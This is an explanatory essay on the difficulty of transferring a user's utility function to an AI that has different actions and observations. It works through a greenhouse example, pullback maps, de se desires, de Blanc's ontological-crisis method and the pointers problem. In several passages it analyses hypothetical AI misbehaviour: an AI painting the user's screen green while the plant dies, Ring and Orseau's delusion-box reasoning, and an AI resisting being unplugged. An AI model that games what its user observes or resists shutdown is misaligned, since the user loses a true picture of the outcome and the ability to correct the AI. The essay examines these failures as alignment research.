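# Transferring a user's utility function to an AI with different actions and observations

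## The problem and the terms needed to state it

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes an agent prefers. Much of decision theory models an agent as maximizing the expected value of its utility function. So does reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring. In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, a natural plan is therefore to find out the user's utility function and give it to the AI.

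The plan is difficult because the standard mathematical models define an outcome as a record of the agent's own actions and observations. A person acts with hands and sees with eyes, but an AI may act through motors or tool calls (commands to other software) and perceive through data feeds. A function that scores the person's record therefore assigns no number to the AI's record of motor commands and sensor readings.

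In a short discussion of alignment near the end of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a mathematical article about agents that treat themselves as part of the physical world, Kosoy and Appel ask what it would take to transfer a loss function from a user to an AI when the two have different action or observation sets. Kosoy's 2023 research agenda contains a broader version of the problem under the heading "Problem 3: Value Ontology". Kosoy objects there that standard theory attaches value to what an agent directly observes, although people care about things they never see, such as how many people suffer from malaria.

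### One greenhouse, two interfaces

Suppose a user wants a greenhouse plant to stay alive. Each day the user either waters the plant or waits, and then looks at a screen that shows a green or a brown picture. The picture is green with probability 0.9 if the plant is alive and 0.2 if it is dead. The user then installs an AI that controls a water valve with three settings (shut, half and full) and reads a soil-moisture number from 0 to 9. The AI can also change the picture on the user's screen.

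*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an interface as a pair of finite sets, the actions A and the observations O, each with at least two members. The user's interface has A = {water, wait} and O = {green, brown}. Each day, the AI chooses one of three valve settings and either leaves the screen alone or puts a green picture on it, so its interface has six actions. It also has ten possible observations.

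A history is the sequence of actions an agent has taken and observations it has received. After three days the user's history might be (water, green), (wait, green), (wait, brown). A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or a probability for each possible next action, after every history. The environment gives a probability for each possible next observation after every history that ends in an action. Abel and colleagues remark that swapping A and O turns every environment into an agent, because the two definitions are so similar in form.

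Both definitions are relative to an interface, so in this theory a single greenhouse counts as two environments. The user's environment, which includes the AI, is a function from waterings and pictures to probabilities of pictures. The AI's environment, which includes the user, is a function from valve settings, screen changes and readings to probabilities of readings.

An agent usually does not know which environment it faces. A prior assigns a probability to each candidate environment before the agent has observed anything. The prior and the policy together determine the probability of every history. The policy's expected utility is the sum, over all histories, of each history's utility multiplied by its probability.

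That leaves the utility function itself. Over a fixed number of days n it has the type

u : (A × O)ⁿ → ℝ

which means that u takes a sequence of n action-observation pairs and returns a real number. The set on the left of the arrow is the function's domain. A loss function is a utility function with the sign reversed, to be minimized. A reward function scores single time steps, and the sum of those scores is a utility.

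For the greenhouse, let u be the number of days on which the screen showed green, so the three-day history above scores 2. This is a sensible choice for a user who sees only the screen. Over ten days, a living plant produces nine green pictures on average and a dead one produces two, so a user who maximizes green days will look after the plant as long as nobody interferes with the screen.

### Two functions with nothing in common

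Write v for a utility function that the AI could have. The two types are then

u : ({water, wait} × {green, brown})ⁿ → ℝ

v : ({shut, half, full} × {leave screen, show green} × {0, …, 9})ⁿ → ℝ

Over three days the user has 4³ = 64 possible histories and the AI has 60³ = 216,000, and no history belongs to both sets. Suppose the AI leaves the screen alone on all three days, sets the valve half open on the first day and shut on the other two, and gets readings of 6, 5 and 3. The user's function assigns this history no score, not even a low one or zero, because it is defined only on the user's histories.

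The sentence "the AI has the user's utility function" has no meaning yet, because two functions are equal only if they have the same domain, and here the domains differ. The weaker claim that the AI's utility function is close to the user's has no meaning yet either, because it would require subtracting one score from the other on a common set of outcomes, and there is no such set.

The problem would remain even if the two sets were the same size. If the AI had a cruder sensor with only two readings, "low" and "high", there would be two ways to pair readings with pictures. The count of green days would become a count of high readings under one pairing and of low readings under the other, and the symbols have no meaning that favours either. Even giving the AI exactly the user's interface would not solve the problem. If the AI had its own screen and u were copied into it symbol for symbol,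 its utility would depend on the pictures on its own screen rather than the user's.

The mismatch can also arise within a single agent. Beren Millidge's 2023 essay *AGI will have learnt utility functions* points out that an agent may add new senses, improve its sensors or take some offline for maintenance, and that each change breaks a utility function defined directly on observations. If the greenhouse AI is fitted with a thermometer, every history it can have from then on falls outside the domain of its old utility function. An AI that needs to keep its goals through a hardware upgrade therefore faces much the same problem as a user who wants to transfer goals to an AI.

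There are two ways to transfer the user's utility function u to the AI. One is to map the AI's histories into a set where u already applies, so that the AI inherits a utility through the mapping (as a pullback, or as a conditional expectation if the mapping is probabilistic). The other is to define a utility function on a third set D, which mentions neither party's interface, and specify how each party's actions and observations relate to D. Candidates for D include the states of the physical world and, in Kosoy and Appel's proposal, facts about which computations the universe runs. Either way, someone must choose the mapping, because u does not determine it.

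### AIXI and the Cartesian agent

Utilities are often defined on an agent's own inputs and outputs. The purest example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes AIXI and its environment as taking turns. In each cycle, AIXI takes an action, such as a limb movement, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. In chess, the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment.

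To choose an action, AIXI considers every computer program that could be turning its actions into its percepts. It discards the programs that contradict its history so far. Each remaining program q gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another counts about a thousandth as much. For each available action AIXI then works out the average total future reward across these weighted programs, on the assumption that it will also choose as well as possible in every later cycle, and it takes the action with the highest average. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) puts the same idea compactly. Let w(ν) be the prior weight of environment ν, and blend all the candidate environments into one:

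ξ = Σ w(ν) · ν

AIXI is the optimal policy in the blended environment ξ.

No computer can run AIXI exactly, because the calculation ranges over all programs. AIXI remains a reference point for theory. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, uses it to describe what it would mean to solve the general reinforcement learning problem.

Hutter's account allows any finite action space and any finite perception space, and once these are fixed, the formula determines the agent completely. This matters for the transfer problem because an AIXI with the user's two actions and an AIXI with the valve's six are separate agents, and nothing in the formula relates them. The plant doesn't appear in the formula either. AIXI maximizes a number that arrives on a channel, so somebody would have to build a device that sends the valve controller a reward. If that device read the user's screen, the controller could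 earn full reward by painting the screen green.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, remove the reward channel from AIXI. Their version accepts any continuous utility function on interaction histories, and they prove that an optimal policy then exists. Continuity matters when histories can be infinite. For example, if an agent gets utility 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at time t, it has no best policy, because waiting one more step always gives slightly more utility. This problem does not arise when the number of steps is fixed. They mention alignment as a motive, because a designer may want a utility function that users can specify. Accepting a utility function is real progress over a bare reward signal, but the function must be defined on the AI's histories, and the user's utility function is defined on the user's histories.

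Agents of this design are called Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. Kosoy and Appel describe the assumption that the universe divides crisply into agent and environment, and that the two interact only through actions and observations. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which is about agents that are part of the world they reason about, uses AIXI as its example of an agent that is not. Kosoy and Appel object that physics contains no such dividing line, and the greenhouse is a small example of the problem. The user's screen counts as part of the user when the boundary is drawn around the user, but as part of the environment when it is drawn around the AI. The figures 0.9 and 0.2 describe a screen that responds to the plant, so they stop being true once the AI uses its access.

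### Hidden states and ontologies

The user cares about the plant, so an obvious approach is to define the utility function on the plant's condition. The usual tool for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Cassandra et al., in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, trace it to operations research and recommend it to AI researchers because agents in real environments rarely have complete information. A POMDP has sets of states, actions and observations. Its transition function gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action, and its observation function gives the probability of each observation in a given state after a given action. It also has a reward function on state-action pairs and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering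 for Large Language Models*, model today's AI agents as POMDPs, where the actions are text or tool calls and the observations are such things as web pages and the results of running code.

The states in a POMDP are hidden, meaning the agent never receives one as input and has to infer it from its history. The user's model of the greenhouse has two states, alive and dead. If the user initially thinks both are equally likely, one green picture raises the probability of "alive" to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82 percent, while one brown picture would lower it to about 11 percent. A reward for "alive" states what the user wants better than a reward for "green", because a painted screen can make the picture green when the plant is dead. It also looks like a reward two agents could share, since pictures and moisture readings can both be evidence about the same plant.

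However, the set of states comes from somebody's model. An agent's ontology is the set of states or entities it uses to model the world. The user's ontology contains a plant that is alive or dead. The AI might predict its moisture readings well with a model of water flow, soil and evaporation in which the plant does not appear, or appears only as a rate at which water leaves the soil. A more detailed model does not solve this problem. Kosoy and Appel note that an agent built to make paperclips might do best to model the universe as quantum fields, and its values would then concern objects that do not appear in its best theory. They call this the ontological crisis problem. A complete physical description of the greenhouse would determine whether the plant is alive, but someone would still have to specify which arrangements of matter count as a living plant. A rule that does this is called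 a bridge rule, and the user's utility function does not contain one.

### Defining alignment and achieving it

Researchers who want to prove that an AI design is safe need a statement to prove, and the natural candidate is that the AI and the user have the same preferences. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* lists the difficulty of defining this among several problems with Cartesian agents. According to the paper, these agents' rewards lie on different spaces, so even formalizing the alignment problem requires a shared domain. Kosoy's agenda adds that there is no natural joint prior over the observation spaces of all agents, which rules out an easy repair using probabilities. Both texts argue for one remedy, the computational domain, so they may overstate the weaknesses of the alternatives, but the mismatch between the reward spaces follows from the definitions.

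Engineers already train useful AI systems without transferring anyone's utility function. The rewards that Li and colleagues list, such as whether an answer is correct or has the right format, score what the AI produces, and a designer can write a function of that kind from scratch for whatever interface the AI has. In the greenhouse, the designer might reward moisture readings between 4 and 7. But whether the new function serves the user depends on how it compares with what the user wants, and that comparison still has no definition. Common sense can substitute for a definition with a houseplant, but it may not be enough when the AI's actions and data are too many or too strange for a designer to judge which sequences of them are good.

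The gap also matters in practice for any scheme in which the AI learns the user's values. Kosoy and Appel consider a toy version in which the AI "somehow learns" the user's loss function. Suppose the AI learns perfectly and the user's values really are the count of green days. The AI then has an exact copy of u, but someone must still decide what "green" refers to in a world where the AI acts. If it refers to pictures on the user's screen, then keeping the plant alive for ten days without touching the screen scores nine points on average, while painting the screen every day scores ten and lets the plant die.

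## Translating utilities from the user's history to the AI's

The most direct way to give the AI a utility is to leave the user's function u alone and translate the AI's history into one that u can score. Kosoy's research agenda, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), considers this for an AI that receives a person's policy and has to pursue the same goals better than the person does (the setting is physicalist superimitation, an alignment protocol that Kosoy proposes). Such an AI could do better simply by having more actions and observations than the person. The agenda supposes that somebody supplies two maps,

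α : A_AI → A_user and ω : O_AI → O_user

and that both are onto, which means that every action and observation of the user is the translation of at least one of the AI's. The AI translates its history step by step and applies u to the result:

v(a₁o₁ … aₙoₙ) = u(α(a₁)ω(o₁) … α(aₙ)ω(oₙ))

Mathematicians call v the pullback of u along α and ω.

In the greenhouse, let α send "shut" to "wait" and both "half" and "full" to "water", whatever the AI does to the screen. Let ω send readings of 4 or more to "green" and lower readings to "brown". The AI history from before, with the valve half open once and then shut twice, and readings of 6, 5 and 3, translates to (water, green), (wait, green), (wait, brown). If u counts green days, it scores 2. Of the AI's 216,000 three-day histories, 2,304 have this same translation. Because the maps are onto, each of the user's 64 histories is the translation of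 some AI history. If ω did not have to be onto, it could send every reading to "green". Every AI history would then get the maximum score, so the AI's actions would not affect its score.

The pullback removes the mismatch of domains, since v is defined on the AI's histories. But requiring the map to be onto is a weak requirement. There are 1,022 onto maps from ten readings to two pictures, and each gives a different v when u counts green days. One of them maps readings 0 through 3 to "green" and so rewards the AI when the greenhouse is dry. Someone who understands both instruments has to choose the map.

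Even a sensible choice of translation loses information. "Half" and "full" have the same translation because the user had only one way to water. Suppose that a half-open valve keeps the soil moist, while a fully open one floods it and rots the roots. Flooded soil gives a reading of 9, which translates to "green", so an AI that opens the valve fully every day scores ten out of ten while the plant dies. A dead plant also draws no water from the soil, so high readings may become more common after it dies. A reading that translates to "green" could then be evidence that the plant is dead, even though a green picture was evidence to the user that it was alive.

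One could put stricter requirements on the maps, for instance that any two AI actions with the same translation give the same probabilities for the next translated observation. This would rule out some bad choices, but not the one above if both valve settings keep the reading at 4 or more, because the requirement only compares readings with each other and doesn't involve the plant.

### "My happiness" and "Alice's happiness"

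Kosoy's own objection to the pullback is that an AI that has the apparent experience of a person enjoying themself is very different from a person who has that experience. This objection would apply even if the maps were perfect. Suppose the user, Alice, wants green pictures because she enjoys looking at them. An AI with a screen and camera just like hers would need no translation, but it could earn the full score by displaying green to its own camera in a locked room, while Alice sees nothing.

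The problem arises when the AI receives a self-regarding utility, one that depends on what happens to whichever agent holds it. When Alice holds them, "maximize my happiness" and "maximize Alice's happiness" recommend the same actions. If the AI holds them instead, the first is about the AI's happiness, while the second is still about Alice's.

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, gives the standard account of this difference. He argues that the object of a desire should be a property, meaning the set of possible individuals that have it. For example, to want to be healthy is to want to be one of the healthy individuals. Philosophers had mostly taken the object to be a proposition, which for Lewis is a set of possible worlds. A desire de dicto concerns only which world is actual, while a desire de se can also concern which of that world's inhabitants one is.

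Lewis's main example is a pair of gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which of the two he is. They lack this knowledge even though they have no further proposition to learn. Desire works the same way. Both gods want exactly the world they have, and neither cares which god he is. If one of them began to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would have a new desire, but he would not want the world to be any different.

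To represent such desires, Lewis uses an idea from the philosopher W. V. Quine and assigns utilities to centered worlds. Quine's example is a cat that is running from a dog and wants to get onto a roof. If a world contains one such cat on a roof and a similar cat in the dog's jaws, whether the cat wants that world depends on which of the two it would be. A centered world specifies this by pairing the world w with a designated individual i. According to Lewis, decision theory stays the same except that probabilities and utilities attach to pairs (w, i).

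In this notation the two goals are easy to tell apart:

"my happiness": U(w, i) = the happiness of i in w

"Alice's happiness": U(w, i) = the happiness of Alice in w, for every i

A utility is self-regarding when its value can change with i while w stays fixed. Alice wants the AI to maximize U(w, Alice), but copying her function into the AI puts the AI in the place of i, so it maximizes U(w, AI) instead. A more exact copy of her mind would not help. Lewis discusses a madman called Heimson who believes he is David Hume, and whose head may match Hume's in every way relevant to that belief. Heimson is still wrong, although Hume was right to believe the same thing, because the belief is about whoever holds it.

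Every utility function on an agent's own history has this character, except the trivial ones that score all histories alike, and the consequences go beyond enjoyment. Wyeth and Hutter note that some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only a finite stretch of history. The missing probability can be read as a chance of death, in which case the utility function must also score histories that break off. In one of their examples, an agent can get a reward of 2 per step instead of 1 by accepting a 50% chance at each step that the interaction ends. With later rewards discounted by half at each step, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. A pullback transfers this caution to the AI's own survival. If someone unplugs the greenhouse AI after four days, it collects at most four green days, however well the plant does afterwards. The AI therefore has a reason, unrelated to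 the plant's health, to prevent the unplugging.

The obvious remedy is to write Alice into the function by name or description. *Where do selfish values come from?*, an essay on decision theory, lists this as one of three designs for a selfish agent. The agent's utility could depend on its own perceptions, as AIXI's does. It could start out covering everyone and narrow with each observation to those who have observed the same thing. Or it could depend on the world and contain a detailed description of the agent. A function with such a description keeps its meaning when it moves to another agent. But the essay points out that people are not born with detailed descriptions of themselves, so Alice's utility function probably does not contain one to copy.

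A commenter replies that a mind could point to itself, and compares this to a file offset in a computer's memory, which refers to different data on a computer with different files. Even perfect duplication fails in one case from the discussion. A person who cares only about their own future experiences is about to become two copies, one of which will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other copy. Before the duplication, the person prefers the two units for the other copy. The copy that chooses has the same self-regarding utility but prefers the one unit for itself.

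### Scoring the user's own history

The agenda also considers an AI that works beside the user, observes the user's actions and observations as well as its own, and maximizes u applied to the user's history. This resembles cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a robot jointly pursue the person's reward, except that the AI knows the user's full policy in advance. This setup requires no choice of translation, and the AI cannot substitute its own experiences for the user's.

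Kosoy objects that this is an experience machine, a term from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who asked whether people would plug into a device that gave them any experiences they liked, none of them real. In the greenhouse, the painted screen is a small experience machine, and once the AI uses it every day, the plant no longer affects the AI's choices.

Knowing Alice's policy can make matters worse. Suppose she dislikes watering, so her utility subtracts a tenth of a point each time she does it, and she waters only after seeing a brown picture. The AI can predict that a painted screen will stop her from watering. The highest-scoring history it can give her is ten days of (wait, green), which earns the full ten points while the plant dries out.

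*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) describes a formal argument of this kind by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who give an agent a "delusion box" that lets it replace observations from the environment with ones it prefers. Suppose the box yields the maximum reward of 1 per step, working without it yields an average of r, and the agent gives probability p to the box's existence. Using the box is worth at least p, and not using it is worth at most rp + (1 − p). The agent will therefore use the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is about 0.91 if r is 0.9, the rate of green pictures with a living plant. Exploration can raise p arbitrarily close to 1. Hibbard cautions that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs. Their box alters the agent's own observations, but the same comparison applies to an AI that alters Alice's, because its score depends on what she observes. An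 AI that learns from feedback on what the user sees has a similar incentive.

Kosoy adds that, in practice, nobody knows how to build an AI that fully observes a person. In the greenhouse example, a log of the screen would be enough, but for a whole person it is unclear what to log. In the agenda, Kosoy asks whether a human's inputs are the light on the retina or the electrical potentials at the edge of the brain, and whether inner monologue counts as input or output.

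### Scoring a history by what it indicates

Perhaps Alice does not value the pictures at all, and only looks at them to find out about the plant. Let X be a set of facts that she does not observe directly, here {alive, dead}, and let U : X → ℝ assign 1 to "alive" and 0 to "dead". Let D be the set of an agent's histories. What *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls the obvious workaround is to take a prior over pairs (x, d) and score each history by the expected utility of the facts given that history:

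U′(d) = E[U(x) | d]

Here U′ is simply the probability that the plant is alive, so from an even prior a green picture scores about 0.82 and a brown one about 0.11, as before. If Alice starts with a probability of only 0.2 that the plant is alive, green scores much less:

U′(green) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 0.53

Brown then scores about 0.03, though her utility U is the same in both cases. U′ combines what she wants with what she believes, so a designer who copied her table of scores into the AI would also copy her beliefs.

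Instead, the AI can keep U and compute its own U′ from its own instruments. Suppose that a moisture reading of 5 has probability 0.2 if the plant is alive and 0.1 if it is dead, while a reading of 9 has probability 0.05 if it is alive and 0.2 if it is dead. If the plant is initially equally likely to be alive or dead, the AI scores a reading of 5 at 0.67 and a reading of 9 at 0.2, whereas the pullback treated both readings as "green".

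This also removes the reward for painting the screen. A painted picture is green whether the plant is alive or dead, so an AI that remembers painting it learns nothing from it, and its estimate stays at 0.5. More generally, the average of U′ over everything the AI might observe equals its prior expectation of U. With unpainted pictures, for example, 0.55 × 0.82 + 0.45 × 0.11 is about 0.5. The AI can therefore raise its expected score, by its own estimate, only by making the plant more likely to live.

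Hibbard had proposed an earlier version of the idea as an answer to the delusion box. The agent first learns a model q of its environment. It then scores a history h by summing over the possible sequences z of the model's internal states:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

In one of Hibbard's two examples, the agent scores 1 whenever its action matches a hidden variable. The environment follows a regular cycle but has a one percent chance of departing from it at each step, so the agent must keep observing to know the variable's value. The agent could overwrite everything it observes, but Hibbard shows that it will not, because it would lose track of the cycle and match the variable less often. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats the problem more generally by splitting a state into an inner state and a self-delusion. A utility defined on the reward the agent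 receives is highest when the delusion fixes that reward at 1, whereas a utility defined only on the inner state does not depend on the delusion.

Hibbard acknowledges that the paper relies on examples and has no theorem for a broad class of agents, and that in a fully deterministic world an agent with an accurate model would have no reason to keep observing. The designer must also specify what the utility refers to in a model that the agent has not yet learned. If the utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy, the agent must find matches for "John Smith" and "healthy" in its model. If it can't, it fails or keeps looking. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world for this to work, but concedes that it cannot work in an environment nobody knows anything about.

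### Kosoy's three objections

Kosoy does not think the conditional expectation solves the problem. One objection is that it may undermine proofs that an agent can learn to act well in reasonable time. These proofs need assumptions about the agent's utility function, and assumptions that are natural for U may make little sense for U′. Suppose U gives one point for each day the plant is alive, so that each day's score depends only on that day's state. If the plant's condition stays the same for two consecutive days and the prior is even, a green picture on the second day is worth 0.95 if the first picture was green and 0.36 if it was brown. An algorithm can therefore no longer rely on each day's reward depending only on that day's observation. It might still work with the right kind of prior, but Kosoy argues that one cannot know without a theory that deals explicitly with utilities on unobserved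 facts.

Another objection is that such proofs would establish less than learning theorists usually want, which is a guarantee that an agent comes close to the best possible score in every environment of some class, not just on average across them. Suppose that the plant belongs to one of two species that no instrument can tell apart. The first lives if the valve is half open and dies if it is fully open, and the second does the reverse. If the AI gives the first species a probability of 0.6, the half-open setting has the highest available U′, 0.6. By choosing it, the AI meets any guarantee stated in terms of U′, whichever species is in the greenhouse. But if the plant is of the second species, it dies, and U is 0 where 1 was possible. U′ didn't cause a bad decision here, since no agent could reliably do better with these instruments. But a guarantee about U′ applies to an average over possible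 universes, so it doesn't ensure a near-best U in the universe Alice lives in.

The last objection, the lack of a natural joint prior over different agents' observation spaces, matters most for the transfer. Alice's prior relates the plant to pictures and the AI's relates it to readings, but together they do not determine how pictures relate to readings. If a living plant gives a green picture with probability 0.9 and a reading of at least 4 with probability 0.8, the probability of both could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8. Someone who knows how the screen and the sensor work can supply this joint probability, so the objection is weak in a greenhouse, but it is much stronger for a general-purpose agent whose prior covers every environment it might meet.

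The translation problem also affects the agenda's definition of alignment, under which an aligned AI maximizes the user's expected utility according to the user's beliefs. Kosoy argues that using the user's beliefs need not hold the AI back, because an AI that starts from Alice's beliefs and sees more evidence will still make better choices than she would. But if Alice is a Cartesian agent, her beliefs concern waterings and pictures, while the AI needs beliefs about valve settings and readings. Copying the formula for her prior does not help because, as Kosoy observes, each Cartesian agent's prior refers to that agent's own actions and observations, so priors with similar formulas mean very different things for different agents. The copied prior would refer to the AI's own inputs, just as a copied wish for "my happiness" would refer to the AI's happiness.

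## Matching the states of two world models

Alice wants a living plant, so her utility function is defined on the states of her own model of the greenhouse. The AI predicts the greenhouse with a different model, so someone has to find the states in that model that correspond to hers. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) studies a version of this problem in which a single agent replaces its world model with a better one. The agent then faces an ontological crisis, as a paperclip maker would if its best theory contained no paperclips.

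A goal defined on percepts would still apply after the agent changed its model, but de Blanc rejects this option because the agent could manipulate its reward signal. De Blanc would rather have a programmer write a utility function for one model that people understand, then translate it automatically to every other model the agent might adopt, before anyone turns the agent on.

### A map from new states to old ones

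The method applies to finite state models, which are POMDPs without the reward. If there are n hidden states, each action x has an n × n matrix Tˣ, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving to state i if the agent takes action x in state j. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each observation (row) in each state (column).

Call the old model O₀ and the new one O₁. The utility function U assigns numbers to the states of O₀. De Blanc looks for a stochastic map φ from O₁ to O₀, which gives a probability distribution over old states for every new state. The translated utility of a new state s is then an average over the old states r:

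(U ∘ φ)(s) = Σ φ(r | s) · U(r)

If φ divides a new state evenly between an old state worth 1 and an old state worth 0, the new state is worth 0.5.

De Blanc wants the choice of φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the new model is the old one with its states renamed, φ should undo the renaming. If the models are nearly the same apart from the names, φ should be close to such a renaming. We can expect a near match because both models describe the same reality.

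To measure the match, de Blanc adds a second map from old states to new ones, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. The test comes from bisimulation in computer science, where each model can simulate the other. Translating a state of the new model into the old model with φ, taking action x there, and translating the result back with φ⁻¹ should give an outcome close to what the new model predicts directly, so φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. The observations should match too, so A₀φ should be close to A₁. Both conditions must also hold in the other direction.

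"Close" refers to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly a distribution q approximates a distribution p:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

It is zero if the two are equal, and infinite if q rules out something that can happen under p. For two matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns. The best φ and φ⁻¹ are those that minimize

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

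(The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each of the two observation terms, which doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices. The paper's text describes the terms given here.)

### A corridor that turns out to be longer

De Blanc tries this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can step left or right, and a step against an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions.

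De Blanc's intuition is that the agent should still go to the right end. With some stretching, one could also argue for stopping one step short, since the corridor is longer than the agent thought. A simple hill-climbing program, which starts from random maps and keeps making small improvements, found several local optima. The best φ from ten runs was:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
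|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

φ matches the new ends to the old ends and splits the new middle position almost evenly between the two old inner ones. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, as intuition suggests. This result depends heavily on the observations. At new position 4 the agent sees neither end, so the observations would match less well if φ gave any probability there to the old right end, which counts against the goal of stopping one step short.

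The match is rougher than the result suggests. Stepping right from the middle of the five-position corridor takes the agent to position 4, but going through the old model gives that position a probability of only about 0.36. It gives 0.50 to position 5, which the agent can't reach in one step, and 0.14 to staying put. Translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the end positions, as De Blanc observes of states in general, but it returns the new middle position to itself with a probability of only 0.276. The goal still transfers because it concerns a position that both models represent well. A goal of standing at old position 2 would have given a utility of 1 at new position 2 and about a half in the middle, and it is hard to say whether that is right.

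De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it is not computationally tractable for large models.

### Why the method needs a shared interface

A more basic obstacle to the transfer from Alice to the AI is that De Blanc's criterion requires both models to have the same actions and observations. De Blanc treats these as fixed properties of the agent's body. The criterion sums over actions x that must occur in both models, and A₁ can only be compared with A₀φ if the rows of both matrices refer to the same observations. The AI in the greenhouse can set the valve half open, but Alice's model has no transition matrix for that action. De Blanc lists replaced sensors and motors among the open extensions.

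Extending the method to search over pairings of actions and observations, as well as over φ, can leave the agent's goal ambiguous. In the corridor example, suppose the agent's new motors are labeled a and b, and its new sensors have equally uninformative labels. Pairing a with "left" and b with "right" gives exactly the same best value of the criterion as the opposite pairing, because the corridor is symmetric. Yet the agent's goal is to stand at the right end under one pairing and at the left end under the other. In de Blanc's example, the shared symbols distinguished the two ends.

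Alternatively, somebody could supply the maps α and ω from the AI's actions and observations to Alice's, as in the pullback on histories. The criterion would then compare T₁ˣ with φ⁻¹T₀^α(x)φ. One advantage over the pullback is that a bad translation can now show up as a bad fit. If "half" and "full" both translate to "water", the old model predicts the same effect for both, while in the AI's model one of them drowns the plant, so the divergence would be large for at least one of the two settings. But a large divergence would only signal a problem, and someone who understands both interfaces would still have to write α and ω.

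### The pointers problem

John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, poses the question for a person and an AI that is supposed to help them. Wentworth models the person as maximizing expected utility in a causal model of the world, most of whose variables are latent, or hidden. Even trees and cars are latent variables, because the eye receives only light. People mostly care about such variables, and about their actual values rather than anyone's estimates of them.

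If the AI uses the person's model, it inherits the person's mistakes about the world. If it uses its own, that model may not contain the variables in the person's utility function. Wentworth's pointers problem is to specify which functions of which variables in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in the person's model, and what "correspond" means.

Asking the person doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures from various possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One of these worlds has a genocide in an obscure country, which the pictures don't show. If mass graves lower a world's rank only when they appear in the pictures, the AI may conclude that the person prefers genocides that stay out of the news. The AI could instead describe its possible actions and ask the person to rank those, but the ranking would only be as good as the person's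 predictions of the consequences. Some actions may not fit into the person's model at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern thinker's model.

Sometimes what a person values corresponds to nothing in the real world, as in Wentworth's example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. Matching is more likely to work for trees, because even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice that the same pattern occurs in many places and that examining one tree provides information about others.

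In a review of the essay, Kosoy notes that this is close to de Blanc's problem and criticizes Wentworth for leaving out that the user is a learner. A person starts with a prior over many world models, so the utility function has to make sense in all of them. Kosoy would arrange this by mapping every hypothesis to one fixed ontological model. In both the review and the agenda, Kosoy argues that an AI with the user's own prior can still outperform the user because it has different actions and observations, the same differences that make the transfer hard. Even greater intelligence can be described this way, by counting access to a programmable computer as one of the AI's peripherals.

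### Natural latents

Wentworth's remark about trees suggests that some concepts depend more on the world than on whoever models it. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) formalizes this idea in a theorem about when one agent's latent variable is guaranteed to be a function of another's.

Take two observable variables X₁ and X₂, usually parts of the world that are separate in space or time. A latent variable Λ is natural over them if it meets two conditions:

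- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

Their standard example is a gas at equilibrium. Any reasonably large chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk provide no information about those of a distant one.

In practice the conditions hold only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. The redundancy error is the entropy H(Λ | Xᵢ), the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one observable. Entropy is 1 bit for a fair coin nobody has looked at and 0 for something already known. The mediation error is the information that X₁ and X₂ still carry about each other once Λ is known.

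Suppose Alice's model has a latent variable Λ and the AI's model has a latent variable B. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both models give the same probabilities for X₁ and X₂, and that each latent variable makes X₁ and X₂ independent. Λ is then a function of every B that meets these assumptions if and only if Λ is natural.

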